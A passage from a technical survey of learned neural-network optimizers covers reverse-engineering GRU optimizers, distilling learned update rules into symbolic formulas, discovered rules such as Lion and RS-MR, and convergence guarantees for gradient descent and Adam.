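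The slope of the update function gets smaller towards both ends, so the optimizer takes smaller steps relative to the gradient after a series of large gradients. The one-number optimizer has the same property, in a milder form:

| Constant gradient | Fixed point of h | Effective learning rate there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.052 |

On each task, the smallest effective learning rate on the curve was about the same as the best learning rate for tuned momentum. The team attributes this to momentum's single learning rate, which must be low enough to handle an occasional large gradient. The learned optimizer can use that low rate when gradients are large and a higher one when they are small, which the team thinks partly explains why it beat momentum.

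RMSProp and Adam also take relatively smaller steps after large gradients, but they store the average of the squared gradient, which doesn't depend on the gradient's sign. Gradients that alternate between 1 and −1 therefore affect this average the same way as a steady gradient of 1. An optimizer with an S-curve would probably react differently, because positive and negative gradients pull its state in opposite directions. In the one-number example, alternating gradients hold the state at about ±0.50, where the effective learning rate is 0.082, while a steady gradient of 1 lowers the rate to 0.052. If the GRUs share this property, they shrink their steps less than RMSProp does when gradients keep changing sign. The paper describes the mechanism only for gradients that stay large for several steps.

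### Where the MNIST optimizer differs

The MNIST task was the only one with noisy gradients, and its optimizer differs from the others in several ways.

With zero gradient, the optimizer has a line of fixed points, and the states for different parameters settled at different positions along it. The effective learning rate varies greatly along the line, so each parameter's position could act as a lasting record of how large its steps should be, whereas the S-curve's effect fades once the gradients become small. The optimizer also uses several momentum modes with different timescales instead of one dominant mode.

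A line of fixed points makes the linear approximation harder to justify. A state that moves along the line doesn't drift back, so the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. The usual justification for the method is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* notes that this gap hasn't caused major problems in practice. Still, the team's account of the MNIST optimizer has weaker theoretical support than its account of the other three.

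The most puzzling feature is the update function, which slopes backwards for large gradients instead of levelling off. Beyond a certain size, a larger gradient produces a smaller update. The team found this in several optimizers trained from different random starting weights. They write that its benefit, if it has one, "remains a mystery." One possible explanation is noise. An extremely large gradient in a small batch may come from a few unusual images, and statisticians sometimes use estimators that give less weight to a measurement the further it lies from the others. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on a learned optimizer, for example by training one on MNIST with less noisy gradients to see if the backward slope disappears.

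### Do layers get different learning rates?

The team also grouped the MNIST network's parameters by layer and by type (weight or bias), and found that the optimizer's average state followed a different path in each group. Biases had much lower effective learning rates than weights, and later layers had higher ones than earlier layers.

A coordinatewise rule can tell layers apart only by their gradient histories. Gradient size is a likely signal, because at the start of training, biases had much larger gradients on average than the weights in later layers. This makes sense for a convolutional layer, where each bias affects every position in the image and its gradient sums the contributions from all of them.

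The researchers stress that these findings are correlations, so the optimizer may be responding to something else that varies with depth and parameter type. The averages for biases are also taken over few parameters, since each convolutional layer has only 16 biases and the final layer has ten.

The result may not reflect a separate mechanism, because an optimizer that reduces its learning rate after large gradients would automatically take smaller steps for biases. The team suspects that the line of fixed points separates biases from weights. A direct test would be to give the optimizer a bias's gradient history, scaled down to the size typical of weights. If the optimizer's state then followed the path that weights usually take, gradient size would be the cause.

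### Known parts, but no account of the whole

Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they lack a full picture of how the mechanisms fit together. This is partly a limitation of their methods. A linear approximation around a single point gives the update function the same slope in every state, so it can't capture clipping, schedules or learning-rate adaptation. It explains momentum well because momentum is a linear rule. The evidence for the other mechanisms comes from how the update function changes from one state to another.

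The mechanisms may also overlap. In the one-number optimizer, moving h away from zero both shifts the update function and reduces its slope, so momentum and learning-rate adaptation are effects of the same change. They may overlap in the GRUs too, because the resting state around which the team found momentum is also the middle of the S-curve. If so, listing the mechanisms separately makes the optimizer look more modular than it is.

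The evidence for each mechanism also varies in strength. The team ran the proposed mechanism alone and compared it with the original only for the optimizer that copied momentum. For clipping, schedules and adaptation, they showed that the network's behavior fits the mechanism in the states they examined, but not how much each mechanism contributes to performance. One could test this by building an optimizer from the four mechanisms and checking whether it matches the GRU's loss, or by blocking one kind of state movement at a time. The paper suggests using data-driven methods or fitted formulas to build such a compressed optimizer.

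All four optimizees are tiny by current standards, and every practice run lasted 200 steps. The team hoped that matching mechanisms to tasks would eventually let them predict where a learned optimizer will work, but they left such predictions for future research. Their results suggest how such a prediction might be made. For instance, if a new task has gradients ten times as large as those in the practice runs, most of them could fall on the flat part of the update function, and the optimizer would take steps of almost the same size whatever the gradient.

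### What is known about newer optimizers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have examined VeLO, µLO or Celo2 in the same way. Metz and colleagues' VeLO paper lists reverse engineering as an open question and cites the GRU study as an example of how to do it. The closest later work has replaced parts of newer optimizers or plotted their outputs.

In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) plotted the learning rates their optimizer's LSTM set on new tasks. The learning rate rose during a warm-up, then repeatedly fell and rose in a pattern resembling cosine schedules. Unlike the clocks inside the GRUs, these schedules stretched or shrank with the planned length of the run, because Celo's LSTM receives the training progress and the loss as inputs. The lengths of the warm-up and decay also varied between tasks.

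They then replaced each half of the optimizer in turn. The full optimizer scored 1.20, where 1 means parity with tuned Adam. The score fell to 1.06 when Adam replaced the learned update rule, and to 0.99 when the learned rule ran without the learned schedule. Both parts therefore matter, and combining them improved the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. Replacing a part measures how much it contributes, but not what it computes.

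The recombination optimizer from October 2026 is easier to inspect because its network only mixes averages of past gradients and scales the result, and anyone can read the mixing weights directly. These weights are never negative and add up to 1, so every update is a form of momentum with an adjustable memory.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* reports an experiment that changed these weights partway through training a small image classifier. The optimizer ran normally for 5 or 15 steps, then gave every period equal weight while keeping the learned scale. The total training loss up to step 200 was 16.4% and 17.0% higher, respectively, than in the unchanged runs. Setting the scale to 1 as well raised the total by 37.0% and 71.5%. On an image transformer, with the scale fixed at 1, all three runs with the learned weights finished, while all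 three with equal weights diverged.

This is good evidence that the learned weights affect training, because the researchers changed only these weights at the moment of the switch. But equal weights are a poor alternative. When all six periods are full, they give the latest gradient a weight of 1/6 and each gradient in the oldest period a weight of only 1/192, a mixture that nobody would choose by tuning for the task. Replacing the learned weights with their average over the run would show whether the optimizer benefits from changing them during the run or has just found one good mixture.

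The same paper reports that, for one group of 64 parameters in a graph network, the size of the updates varied 13-fold during training, while the scale set by the optimizer's network stayed between 0.74220 and 0.74257. The optimizer was in effect using a constant learning rate for that group, and the updates changed size because the stored gradients did. At least for those parameters, it had no equivalent of the GRUs' learning-rate adaptation.

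### Which questions are left when momentum is built in

Most newer optimizers have momentum built in, so they don't have to learn it. Celo2 keeps three running averages of the gradient, with constants of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and Huang and colleagues list the same values for small_fc. These constants play the same role as the eigenvalues that Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to extract from their GRUs. Meta-training can adjust the constants in the version of small_fc that *PyLO* (2025) describes, but they are still three numbers that can be read directly.

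The remaining question is what the small network does with these averages. The network has no memory of its own, so it has no fixed points to find, and the update function is the more useful tool. The update function needs some adaptation, because it assumes that a parameter's change depends only on that parameter's own gradients. The optimizer in *Celo2* rescales its inputs using the whole weight matrix and then orthogonalizes the network's output, so each parameter's update depends on all the others in its matrix. Researchers could still plot the network's output before orthogonalization.

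Celo2's network might have learned quite a simple rule, since using the network in place of Muon's momentum average hardly changed the final loss. The rule could be close to a mixture of Celo2's three momentum averages. Fitting such a mixture to the network's outputs would be a quick test, and would also show which gradients, if any, the network handles differently from the mixture.

VeLO is much harder to analyze. Its LSTM outputs another network's weights instead of a parameter change, so it has no simple update function. One of the LSTM's inputs, the training progress, changes at every step, so its state never gets a constant input under which it could settle. A researcher would have to hold the progress and the loss at chosen values, find the fixed points for each combination, and then work out what the resulting small networks do. Studying one tensor's LSTM alone would also miss what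 it receives from the other tensors' LSTMs.

Methods from language-model research, such as sparse autoencoders, might help here. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to. It needs many recorded examples of that activity, such as the LSTM outputs that VeLO's developers collected for their t-SNE plot. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of a learned optimizer.

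## Can a learned update rule be rewritten as a formula?

Some learned update rules can be approximated by a formula. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues fitted formulas to six trained optimizers. The formulas closely matched the optimizers that receive Adam-like averages as input, and trained models almost as well. For the 2016 LSTM optimizer, which receives raw gradients, the best formulas captured only about half of the variation in the updates. Researchers who want a readable rule can also search for one directly, without first training an optimizer network. The discovered formulas that people use came from this kind of search.

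### Searching for the shape of a formula

Ordinary regression fits the constants in a formula of fixed shape, such as y = ax + b, to data. Symbolic regression searches for the shape as well. It scores a population of candidate formulas on accuracy and length, then copies the better ones with random changes, such as replacing addition with multiplication, inserting a function, deleting a term or adjusting a constant. After many rounds, it returns a list of formulas ranging from short and rough to long and accurate.

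Suppose the data come from the rule −0.1 tanh(g), where g is the gradient. A random change that turns the candidate −0.1g into −0.1 tanh(g) makes the fit perfect but adds one operation. The two rules are almost identical for small gradients, so if the data contain no large gradients, the improvement in fit is too small to justify the extra operation.

The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the formula's average squared error to the variance of the learned rule's outputs. A perfect formula has an R² of 1, and a formula that always predicts the average output has an R² of 0.

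### From network to formula

Searching for a good optimizer this way is slow, because testing a candidate means training a model with it. Zheng and colleagues therefore split the work. Meta-training finds a good rule, and symbolic regression only has to copy it. Their method, symbolic distillation, works as follows:

1. Meta-train a network optimizer on a small problem, which takes 3 to 10 minutes.
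2. Run the optimizer and record 5,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. For the LSTM optimizer, the inputs are the last 20 gradients of one parameter, rescaled to have a variance of 1.
3. Evolve formulas that predict the output from the inputs. The building blocks are arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials and a few functions that bend or level off, such as tanh. This takes about five hours on an ordinary processor.
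4. Choose a formula of moderate length that fits well.
5. If the formula is meant for a larger task, treat its constants as trainable weights and meta-train them on that task, which takes up to 20 hours.

The formula has no recurrent state, so it has to reconstruct whatever the LSTM remembers from those 20 gradients.

### The LSTM optimizer's formula, term by term

Zheng and colleagues trained the 2016 design on small convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits. One of the formulas they obtained is

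change in θ = 0.013 e^(−0.835 asinh(t)) · [erfc(sinh(g(t)) + c₀ tanh(g(t)) + c₁ tanh(g(t−1)) + … + c₁₉ tanh(g(t−19))) − 1]

where t is the step number, g(t) is the gradient at step t, and c₀ to c₁₉ are constants whose values the paper leaves out.

The part before the bracket is a step size that falls from 0.013 at t = 0 to 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. After the first few steps, asinh(t) is close to log(2t), so the step size is close to 0.0073 / t^0.835. The LSTM receives no step count, so this term must represent a change in its state, perhaps a clock like the ones that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their GRUs.

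The sum of tanh terms combines past gradients, each with its own weight. It resembles momentum if older gradients have smaller weights, except that tanh limits how much any one gradient can add. The current gradient also enters through sinh, which grows quickly (sinh(0.5) is 0.52 and sinh(3) is 10).

The function erfc(z) − 1 is an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to −1 as z rises and passes through 0 at z = 0. It moves the parameter downhill and prevents any update from exceeding the step size. If all the c's were zero, a gradient of 0.5 would move the parameter down by 54% of the step size, and a gradient of 3 by almost all of it.

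Researchers also found momentum, a decaying step size and soft clipping when they studied the states of other small recurrent optimizers. Adding up the formula's largest possible steps shows that no parameter can move by more than 0.1 in the first 100 steps, or by more than 0.2 in the first 10,000, so the rule would almost stop learning in a long run. This limit would be hard to see in the LSTM's 5,141 weights, but it applies to the LSTM only if the formula matches it well.

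### How well the formulas match

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues first applied it to rules they already knew, using gradients from training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Known rule | What symbolic regression returned | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, −0.01g | The same rule | 1.0 |
| Momentum with β = 0.6 | Weights of 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12 on the last five gradients (the true ones are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.13), and one asinh term for older gradients | 0.97 |
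| Adam with β₁ = 0.9 | A weighted sum of gradients over the root of a sum of squares, with stray asinh terms | 0.89 |

They conclude that the method faithfully reproduces known equations, but it got a term wrong in another of their tests. The target was an invented rule containing the term e^(g(t−4)). The recovered formula replaced this term with 1.0007 + g(t−4) and scored an R² of 0.98. The two expressions nearly agree for a gradient of 0.1 (1.105 against 1.101), but for a gradient of 3 they give 20.1 and 4.0. So a formula can have a high R² and still be inaccurate for the large gradients that make optimizers fail.

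The fits were also worse on other problems. In the paper's appendix, the R² on two small problems is 0.25 and 0.31 for a version of Adam, and 0.83 and 0.85 for momentum. The next table gives the R² for three of the learned optimizers and the losses that all six reached. For the losses, Zheng and colleagues distilled each optimizer on a small digit classifier and tested it on a deeper one.

| Optimizer | R² on two problems | Loss with the network | Loss with the formula |
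|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 LSTM | 0.46, 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 2016 LSTM with improved meta-training | not given | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| RNNprop | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| RNNprop with improved meta-training | not given | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Smaller RNNprop | not given | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Smaller RNNprop with extra inputs | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The formulas for the RNNprop family (the 2017 design that receives Adam-like inputs) perform almost as well as the networks they replace, and the differences are well within the spread between runs. The LSTM's formulas perform much worse than the LSTM itself. When Zheng and colleagues trained the LSTM on three different problems, they also got three formulas with different shapes, one similar to gradient descent and another to Adam. RNNprop with extra inputs gave the same shape each time.

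When formulas fit as loosely as they do for the LSTM, quite different ones can score about the same. On one problem, a formula with hyperbolic functions scored 0.54 and one without them scored 0.53. If the gradient stays at 1, they change θ by −0.038 and −0.042 per step. If it stays at −1, the first correctly increases θ by 0.038 per step, but the second, as printed, hardly changes θ because it squares the gradients and loses their sign. This is probably an error in the printed formula. A reader with a calculator can find such a problem in a formula, which is an advantage over a list of weights.

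A formula that closely fits a network's updates can still fail when it is used for training. Suppose the network's rule is gradient descent with a step size of 1.9 on a parameter with curvature 1. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.9, so training converges. A formula whose updates are 6% too large has an R² of 0.996, but it multiplies the distance by −1.014, so after 500 steps the distance is about 1,000 times as large as at the start. R² also depends mostly on the largest updates. If half of the recorded updates are 100 times the size of the rest, a formula that copies the large ones and outputs zero for the small ones has an R² of 0.9999, but it would leave parameters unchanged whenever the network would make a small update.

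### Measuring memory and complexity

Zheng and colleagues used the formulas to define two measures for comparing optimizers. The temporal perception field is the average age of the gradients that a rule uses, weighted by the size of their constants:

Σ i |c_i| / Σ |c_i|

Momentum gives the gradient from i steps ago a weight proportional to β^i. The weights β^i sum to 1/(1 − β), and the ages multiplied by these weights sum to β/(1 − β)². The weighted average age of the gradients is therefore β/(1 − β), which is 9 steps for β = 0.9. For gradient descent, the average age is 0 because it uses only the current gradient.

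The reported values for the LSTM optimizer are 25.2, and 27.4 with improved meta-training. Neither is possible with a window of 20 steps, because the oldest gradient would be 19 steps old and equal weights would give 9.5. The paper uses a 20-step window unless it specifies otherwise, and its appendix doesn't give a longer one. The appendix also includes LSTM formulas for two of the three problems in the average, and they go back only two and four steps. Until someone explains the 25.2, we can't use it to conclude how far back the LSTM's memory extends.

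RNNprop scores 5.3 and 2.4 for its two inputs, but those inputs already contain running averages, and the measure doesn't count the memory in them. Adam scores 0 when measured the same way. RNNprop's scores therefore can't show that it has a shorter memory than the LSTM.

Mapping complexity measures the length of the simplest formula that matches the optimizer within a set error, counting the operations, the kinds of operation and the inputs. Gradient descent scores 1, the LSTM 182.9, RNNprop 104.7 and its simplest relative 67.0. For momentum, Zheng and colleagues give the approximation i₀²/2, where i₀ is the age at which a gradient's weight has fallen to 5%. With β = 0.9, i₀ is 28.4 and the score is 404, more than twice the LSTM's. Momentum scores this high because the formulas can't store anything. It takes one short line with a running average, but without one the formula has to list every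 past gradient with its own weight.

The team also reports that, among optimizers with the same inputs, those with higher values on both measures had lower losses. This rests on only two pairs of optimizers, and the smaller RNNprop is a counterexample because it has the same inputs as RNNprop but a lower complexity and a lower loss.

### A formula with new constants

For a larger test, the team chose the smaller RNNprop with extra inputs, which had the lowest loss. Its formula is

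change in θ = −Σ W · γ tanh(x/γ)

where the sum runs over three Adam-like inputs x at each of the recent steps. The function γ tanh(x/γ) leaves small inputs almost unchanged and limits large ones to γ. The rule is therefore a weighted sum of clipped inputs, which is easy to understand as a type. With a 20-step window it has about 60 weights W, though, and nobody has explained their values. Keeping that history would also take 60 numbers per parameter, or 5.6 gigabytes for ResNet-50, not far below the 7.5 that the 2016 LSTM needs.

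Zheng and colleagues then meta-trained the constants on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 and tested the formula on the same task. It reached 95.40% accuracy, against 95.31% for the best setting of gradient descent with momentum. The difference is nine of the 10,000 test images, less than half the sampling error of either figure. On ResNet-152 with CIFAR-100, the formula was less accurate than momentum with a cosine schedule, at 78.07% against 80.26%. On MobileNetV2, it was slightly more accurate, at 75.22% against 74.90%.

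Before its constants were retuned, the formula reached between 91.3% and 94.4% accuracy, depending on the problem the network was trained on. The version that beat momentum has the trained network's general form, but its constants came from another round of training, so it doesn't describe that network. On the same test, the formulas from the LSTM optimizer reached only 10.0%, 70.7% and 84.5% after retuning, and guessing would get 10%.

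Better evidence that the formula is useful comes from fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on six standard text tasks without adjusting the constants again. The formula beat AdamW on all six, for example by 91.5% to 89.2% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. But both used a learning rate of 0.0005, ten times the highest rate that BERT's developers recommended, which may have hurt AdamW more.

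### What a successful fit can establish

Zheng and colleagues argue that distillation is useful because it can reveal whether a learned rule is simple, which is not apparent from the trained network. They raise the objection that simple rules are easy to interpret in any form, so distillation deserves no credit, and they agree that the readability comes from simplicity. After finding that RNNprop's rule was simple, they cut its LSTM from two layers to one, and the loss fell from 0.12 to 0.09.

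Rewriting a learned rule as a formula is informative when the formula fits well. RNNprop's formula fits well, trains models about as well as the network, and keeps the same form when the practice problem or the random seed changes. This is decent evidence that RNNprop's LSTM does little more than add up clipped versions of its inputs. A poor fit is much harder to interpret, because the network's rule may be complicated or the search may have missed a simple one, as it did with Adam, where the fit had an R² of 0.25. Either could be true of the LSTM optimizer.

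Longer formulas don't solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues tried formulas of complexity 10, 100 and 200 on the ResNet-50 task and got accuracies of 93.5%, 95.4% and 12.0%. They attribute the drop at complexity 200 to overfitting, since a long formula can fit the noise in the recorded examples.

### Formulas without a network

Searching for formulas directly avoids the question of whether the formula matches a network, because the formula is the optimizer. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network to write update formulas as strings of symbols. Each formula trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs (passes through the data), and the resulting accuracy was the reward. The search took less than a day on 100 processors. One of the rules it found, PowerSign, is

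change in θ = −α e^(sign(g) · sign(m)) g

where m is the running average of the gradient. If the gradient and its average have the same sign, the step is 2.72 times as large as in gradient descent, and otherwise it is 0.37 times as large. The related AddSign doubles the step in the first case and skips it in the second. Without further search, the discovered rules improved an ImageNet classifier by up to 0.4 percentage points and also helped a translation system.

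Lion came from a larger search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, in which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved short programs built from 45 mathematical functions, starting from AdamW. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and tested 20,000 to 30,000 of them on small tasks. This took about 100 TPU-months in total, compared with 4,000 for VeLO. Starting from AdamW mattered, because a random search through two million programs found nothing as good.

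A common failure was that programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. The team therefore retested the best programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. The winner still looked untidy. Without its clipping steps and other extras, it was

m ← 0.101g + 0.899v, then v ← −0.109g + 1.109m, then update = m / √(m²)

A number divided by the root of its own square is its sign, so the last step is sign(m). Substituting the first line into the second gives v ← 0.003g + 0.997v, a running average with a very long memory. People made these simplifications by hand, dropped the extras after finding that quality didn't suffer, and rounded the constants. The result is Lion:

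θ ← θ − α[sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λθ], then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The term λθ is weight decay. By the measure above, the gradients in the published rule are about 90 steps old on average, compared with about 300 in the program the search found, so even here the readable version is a slightly different optimizer.

The image transformer ViT-B/16 reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet when trained with Lion, compared with 75.5% with AdamW. Lion also stores one number per parameter instead of two. On a very large text dataset, its loss curves were no better than Adafactor's. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that also ended with sign-based updates and no bias correction.

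*Navigating LLM Valley* praises Lion as compact and interpretable, but warns that rules found on small tasks need careful checking at larger sizes. In *Generalizable Symbolic Optimizer Learning*, Song, Zeng and colleagues (2024) avoid small stand-in tasks by learning a formula directly on the task it is meant for.

### Networks, distilled formulas and language models compared

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, tested several of these approaches on the same problems. For each learned part of reinforcement learning they studied, including optimizers, they trained a network, copied it into other networks, distilled it into a formula by the method of Zheng and colleagues, and asked a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) to write code that did the same job. They acknowledge that their readability ratings are subjective. Their overall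 ratings were as follows.

| Method | Extra training runs needed | Readability | Scaling to many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained network | Many | Bad | Best |
| Copy into a network of the same size | None | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium | Bad |
| Code written by a language model | Few | Good | Medium |

Distillation into a formula worked for a learned part of the loss function that had seven inputs. It worked poorly for a simple optimizer with eight inputs, and one formula produced invalid numbers on new tasks. For a richer optimizer called OPEN, the search produced nearly constant formulas. Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt to distill recurrent optimizers, because a 20-step window over 19 or 20 inputs gives at least 380 variables. That is discouraging for distilling VeLO. Celo2 and small_fc are more promising candidates because they have no recurrent state,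 but neither did the simple optimizer that distilled poorly.

Formulas scored only medium on readability because they contained so many constants. The language model explained its code in plain language, but it needed a good hand-designed rule to start from and a learning rate tuned for each environment. In one test its best proposal was almost identical to Adam, and that proposal beat the meta-trained network on new tasks. The language model dates from early 2025 and is far behind current ones, so the ratings for language models may well be out of date.

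### Update rules written by language models in 2026

More recent systems let language models run the whole search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) has models write complete update rules as code and keeps those that perform best. IBM's *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to propose, combine, repair and review optimizers, starting from Adam, AdamW and Muon. Each candidate trained a small language model on Shakespeare's text. In some searches Claude had to write a theory along with the code, and in others only the code and a short summary.

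Requiring a model to write a theory for its update rule didn't lead to better optimizers, though Mroueh and colleagues found that it more often produced clean and interpretable ones. In the most productive setup, the best rule had a validation loss of 1.778 with the theory and 1.766 without it, against 2.442 for Adam. In tests on small classifiers, the losses were 0.535 with the theory and 0.426 without it. In one search, the reviewing model rejected the rule with the lowest loss because it judged the rule's correction for the early steps to be wrong. So a rule can perform well even if the reasoning behind it is faulty, and the model's explanation of its rule needs as much checking as the code.

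*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts its language models to a small programming language for optimizers, and a compiler rejects invalid rules before any training. The best rule it found, RS-MR, changes Muon in a few ways and fits in seven lines. On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters trained for 3,000 steps, RS-MR reached 0.798 bits per byte (lower is better), against 0.803 for Muon, 0.898 for AdamW and 0.920 for Lion. It beat Muon at every checkpoint and used 0.4% more optimizer memory. But the margin over Muon is small, and most of the evidence comes from this one benchmark.

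### Is a readable formula understood?

Lion's update rule is easy to read, but its discoverers had only an intuitive explanation for why it works. They suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a model do well on new data. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), the theory was not fully understood until later studies. One of them showed in 2024 that Lion minimizes the loss subject to the constraint that no parameter exceeds 1/λ in absolute value.

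The constraint follows from the formula. The sign term is always between −1 and 1. If θ is greater than 1/λ, then λθ is greater than 1, so the bracket is positive whatever the gradient is, and θ shrinks. With λ = 0.1, for example, every parameter ends up between −10 and 10. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (Dong, Li and Lin, 2024) later proved that Lion converges, and at what rate. These results came after the formula was in use, but such a proof needs a formula, and nobody has one for the LSTM optimizer.

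Li and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of RS-MR's advantage over Muon to future work, but some parts of the rule can be analyzed with the same kind of arithmetic. The rule splits each weight matrix into blocks and multiplies each block's update by two gates, which are larger when the momentum or the proposed update points the same way as the current gradient. If neither does, the block gets about a quarter of the full update.

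RS-MR also divides the update by a damping factor, 1 + 0.3σ(r/0.1), which Li and colleagues say prevents excessively large updates. Here r measures the size of the momentum and is never negative, and σ is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Since σ is at least 0.5 when its input isn't negative, the factor lies between 1.15 and 1.3 and shrinks every update by 13% to 23%. If r is small, the factor is nearly constant, and the learning rate could absorb it. Removing the factor and training again would show whether it makes a difference.

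## What grounds are there for trusting a learned optimizer?

The strongest reason to trust an optimizer would be a proof that it works. Gradient descent has a short proof, but it depends on a property that an ordinary trained network lacks.

### The guarantee behind gradient descent

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. For f(θ) = 5θ² the gradient is 10θ, so L is 10. On a smooth loss, any move d satisfies

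f(θ + d) ≤ f(θ) + ∇f · d + (L/2)‖d‖²

The term ∇f · d is the change that the slope predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can add to it. Gradient descent chooses d = −α∇f. Substituting this gives the descent inequality:

f(θ − α∇f) ≤ f(θ) − α(1 − αL/2)‖∇f‖²

Every step size α between 0 and 2/L therefore lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero. At θ = 1, the example has a loss of 5 and a gradient of 10. With α = 0.05, the loss must fall by at least 0.05 × 0.75 × 100 = 3.75, and it falls by exactly that amount, to 1.25. With α = 0.3, which is above the limit of 0.2, θ jumps to −2 and the loss rises to 20.

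The loss can't fall forever, so the guaranteed reduction at each step must shrink toward zero, and so must the gradient. On a convex loss, this means gradient descent converges to the minimum. On a neural network's loss, it may converge to a poor solution where the gradient is also zero. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a step size below 2/L, but in practice gradients come from random batches and L is unknown. So even gradient descent has no full guarantee when it trains neural networks.

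A learned optimizer changes θ by g, the output of a network. The smoothness inequality still holds with d = g, but it guarantees a lower loss only if −∇f · g is greater than (L/2)‖g‖², which means the update must point downhill and not be too long. The design of the 2016 LSTM doesn't enforce this condition, and meta-training makes it likely only for gradients like those in the practice tasks. The network can also output a nonzero update when the gradient is zero, which can move θ away from a minimum it has already reached.

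### Adam lacks a full guarantee too

Theorists often judge an optimizer by its average regret: its average loss per step, minus the average loss of the best fixed parameter value. If the optimizer converges, its average regret goes to zero. In the counterexample with gradients of 3, −1 and −1, Adam's doesn't, because the parameter ends up at the worst point of the allowed interval. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed that for every fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which covers the settings people normally use, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret doesn't go to zero.

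*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, July 2026) removed that condition. Its example repeats the gradients 2 + δ, −1, −1 for some small positive δ. They sum to δ, so θ should decrease, but for any β₁ and β₂ there is a δ small enough that Adam increases it. The same holds for AdamW and Muon. Muon's case is easy to check because, for a single parameter, its orthogonalization keeps only the sign of the momentum. With β = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the momentum settles into a cycle of 0.111, −0.0004 and −0.100, so Muon moves θ down once and up twice in each cycle.

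This example has limited practical importance. By Heilman and Mohanty's formulas, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 0, Adam moves the wrong way only if the large gradient is below about 2.00005, and its average regret is then less than 0.00004 per step. Reddi and colleagues' general examples allow a bigger imbalance, but with β₂ = 0.999 they need a rare gradient about 1,000 times the size of the others.

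Whether Adam converges also depends on whether the problem or the settings are chosen first. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) points out that Reddi and colleagues build a different problem for each pair of β₁ and β₂. If the problem is fixed first, some choice of β₁ and β₂ makes Adam converge.

Other results describe how Adam behaves on noisy data. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) proves that Adam and RMSProp can't converge if the batch size is bounded and the learning rate doesn't shrink to zero. This is a mild restriction, since people usually reduce the learning rate anyway. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) shows that, on simple quadratic losses with random data, Adam finds the true minimum if and only if the data are distributed symmetrically. The extreme case β₁ = β₂ = 0, where Adam uses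 only the sign of each gradient, shows why. If the data points are 0, 0 and 3 and the loss is the squared distance to a random one, the expected loss is lowest at their mean, 1. But two of every three gradients move θ towards 0, so Adam goes to the median, 0, instead.

Reddi and colleagues also proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest value v has reached so far instead of the current v. AMSGrad has a proof of convergence on convex problems, but Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

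Adam's advantages over a learned optimizer are practical. Good values for its four constants carry over from one project to the next. Heilman and Mohanty list the settings for BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models from four labs. All used β₁ = 0.9, with β₂ at 0.999 for BERT and 0.95 for the others.

Adam's failures have known causes. In the counterexamples, it fails to converge because a rare large gradient fades too quickly from its running average of squared gradients, which suggests raising β₂ or switching to AMSGrad. When the learned optimizer VeLO diverges, users have no comparable diagnosis. Adam also has a long record of use, with nearly 250,000 citations of the original paper. That record doesn't prove Adam is reliable, but it is evidence from far more tasks and much larger models than any learned optimizer has been tested on.

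### Checking each step before taking it

A user who doesn't trust a network's steps can check them. Take f(θ) = 5θ² at θ = 1 again, where the loss is 5. Suppose the learned optimizer proposes a move of −0.3. The loss at 0.7 is 2.45, so a simple guard keeps the move. If the optimizer proposes −2.5 instead, the loss at −1.5 is 11.25. The guard discards that move and takes a gradient step with step size 0.05, which brings θ to 0.5 and the loss to 1.25.

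A guard that requires the loss to fall at every step can block useful steps. Consider the loss (θ₁² + 10θ₂²)/2, which is 5.5 at the starting point (1, 1). Gradient descent with a step size of 1 and then 0.1 reaches the minimum in two steps, but the first step moves θ₂ to −9 and raises the loss to 405. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) reports that learned step sizes often go well beyond the classical limit of 2/L, which is 0.2 here.

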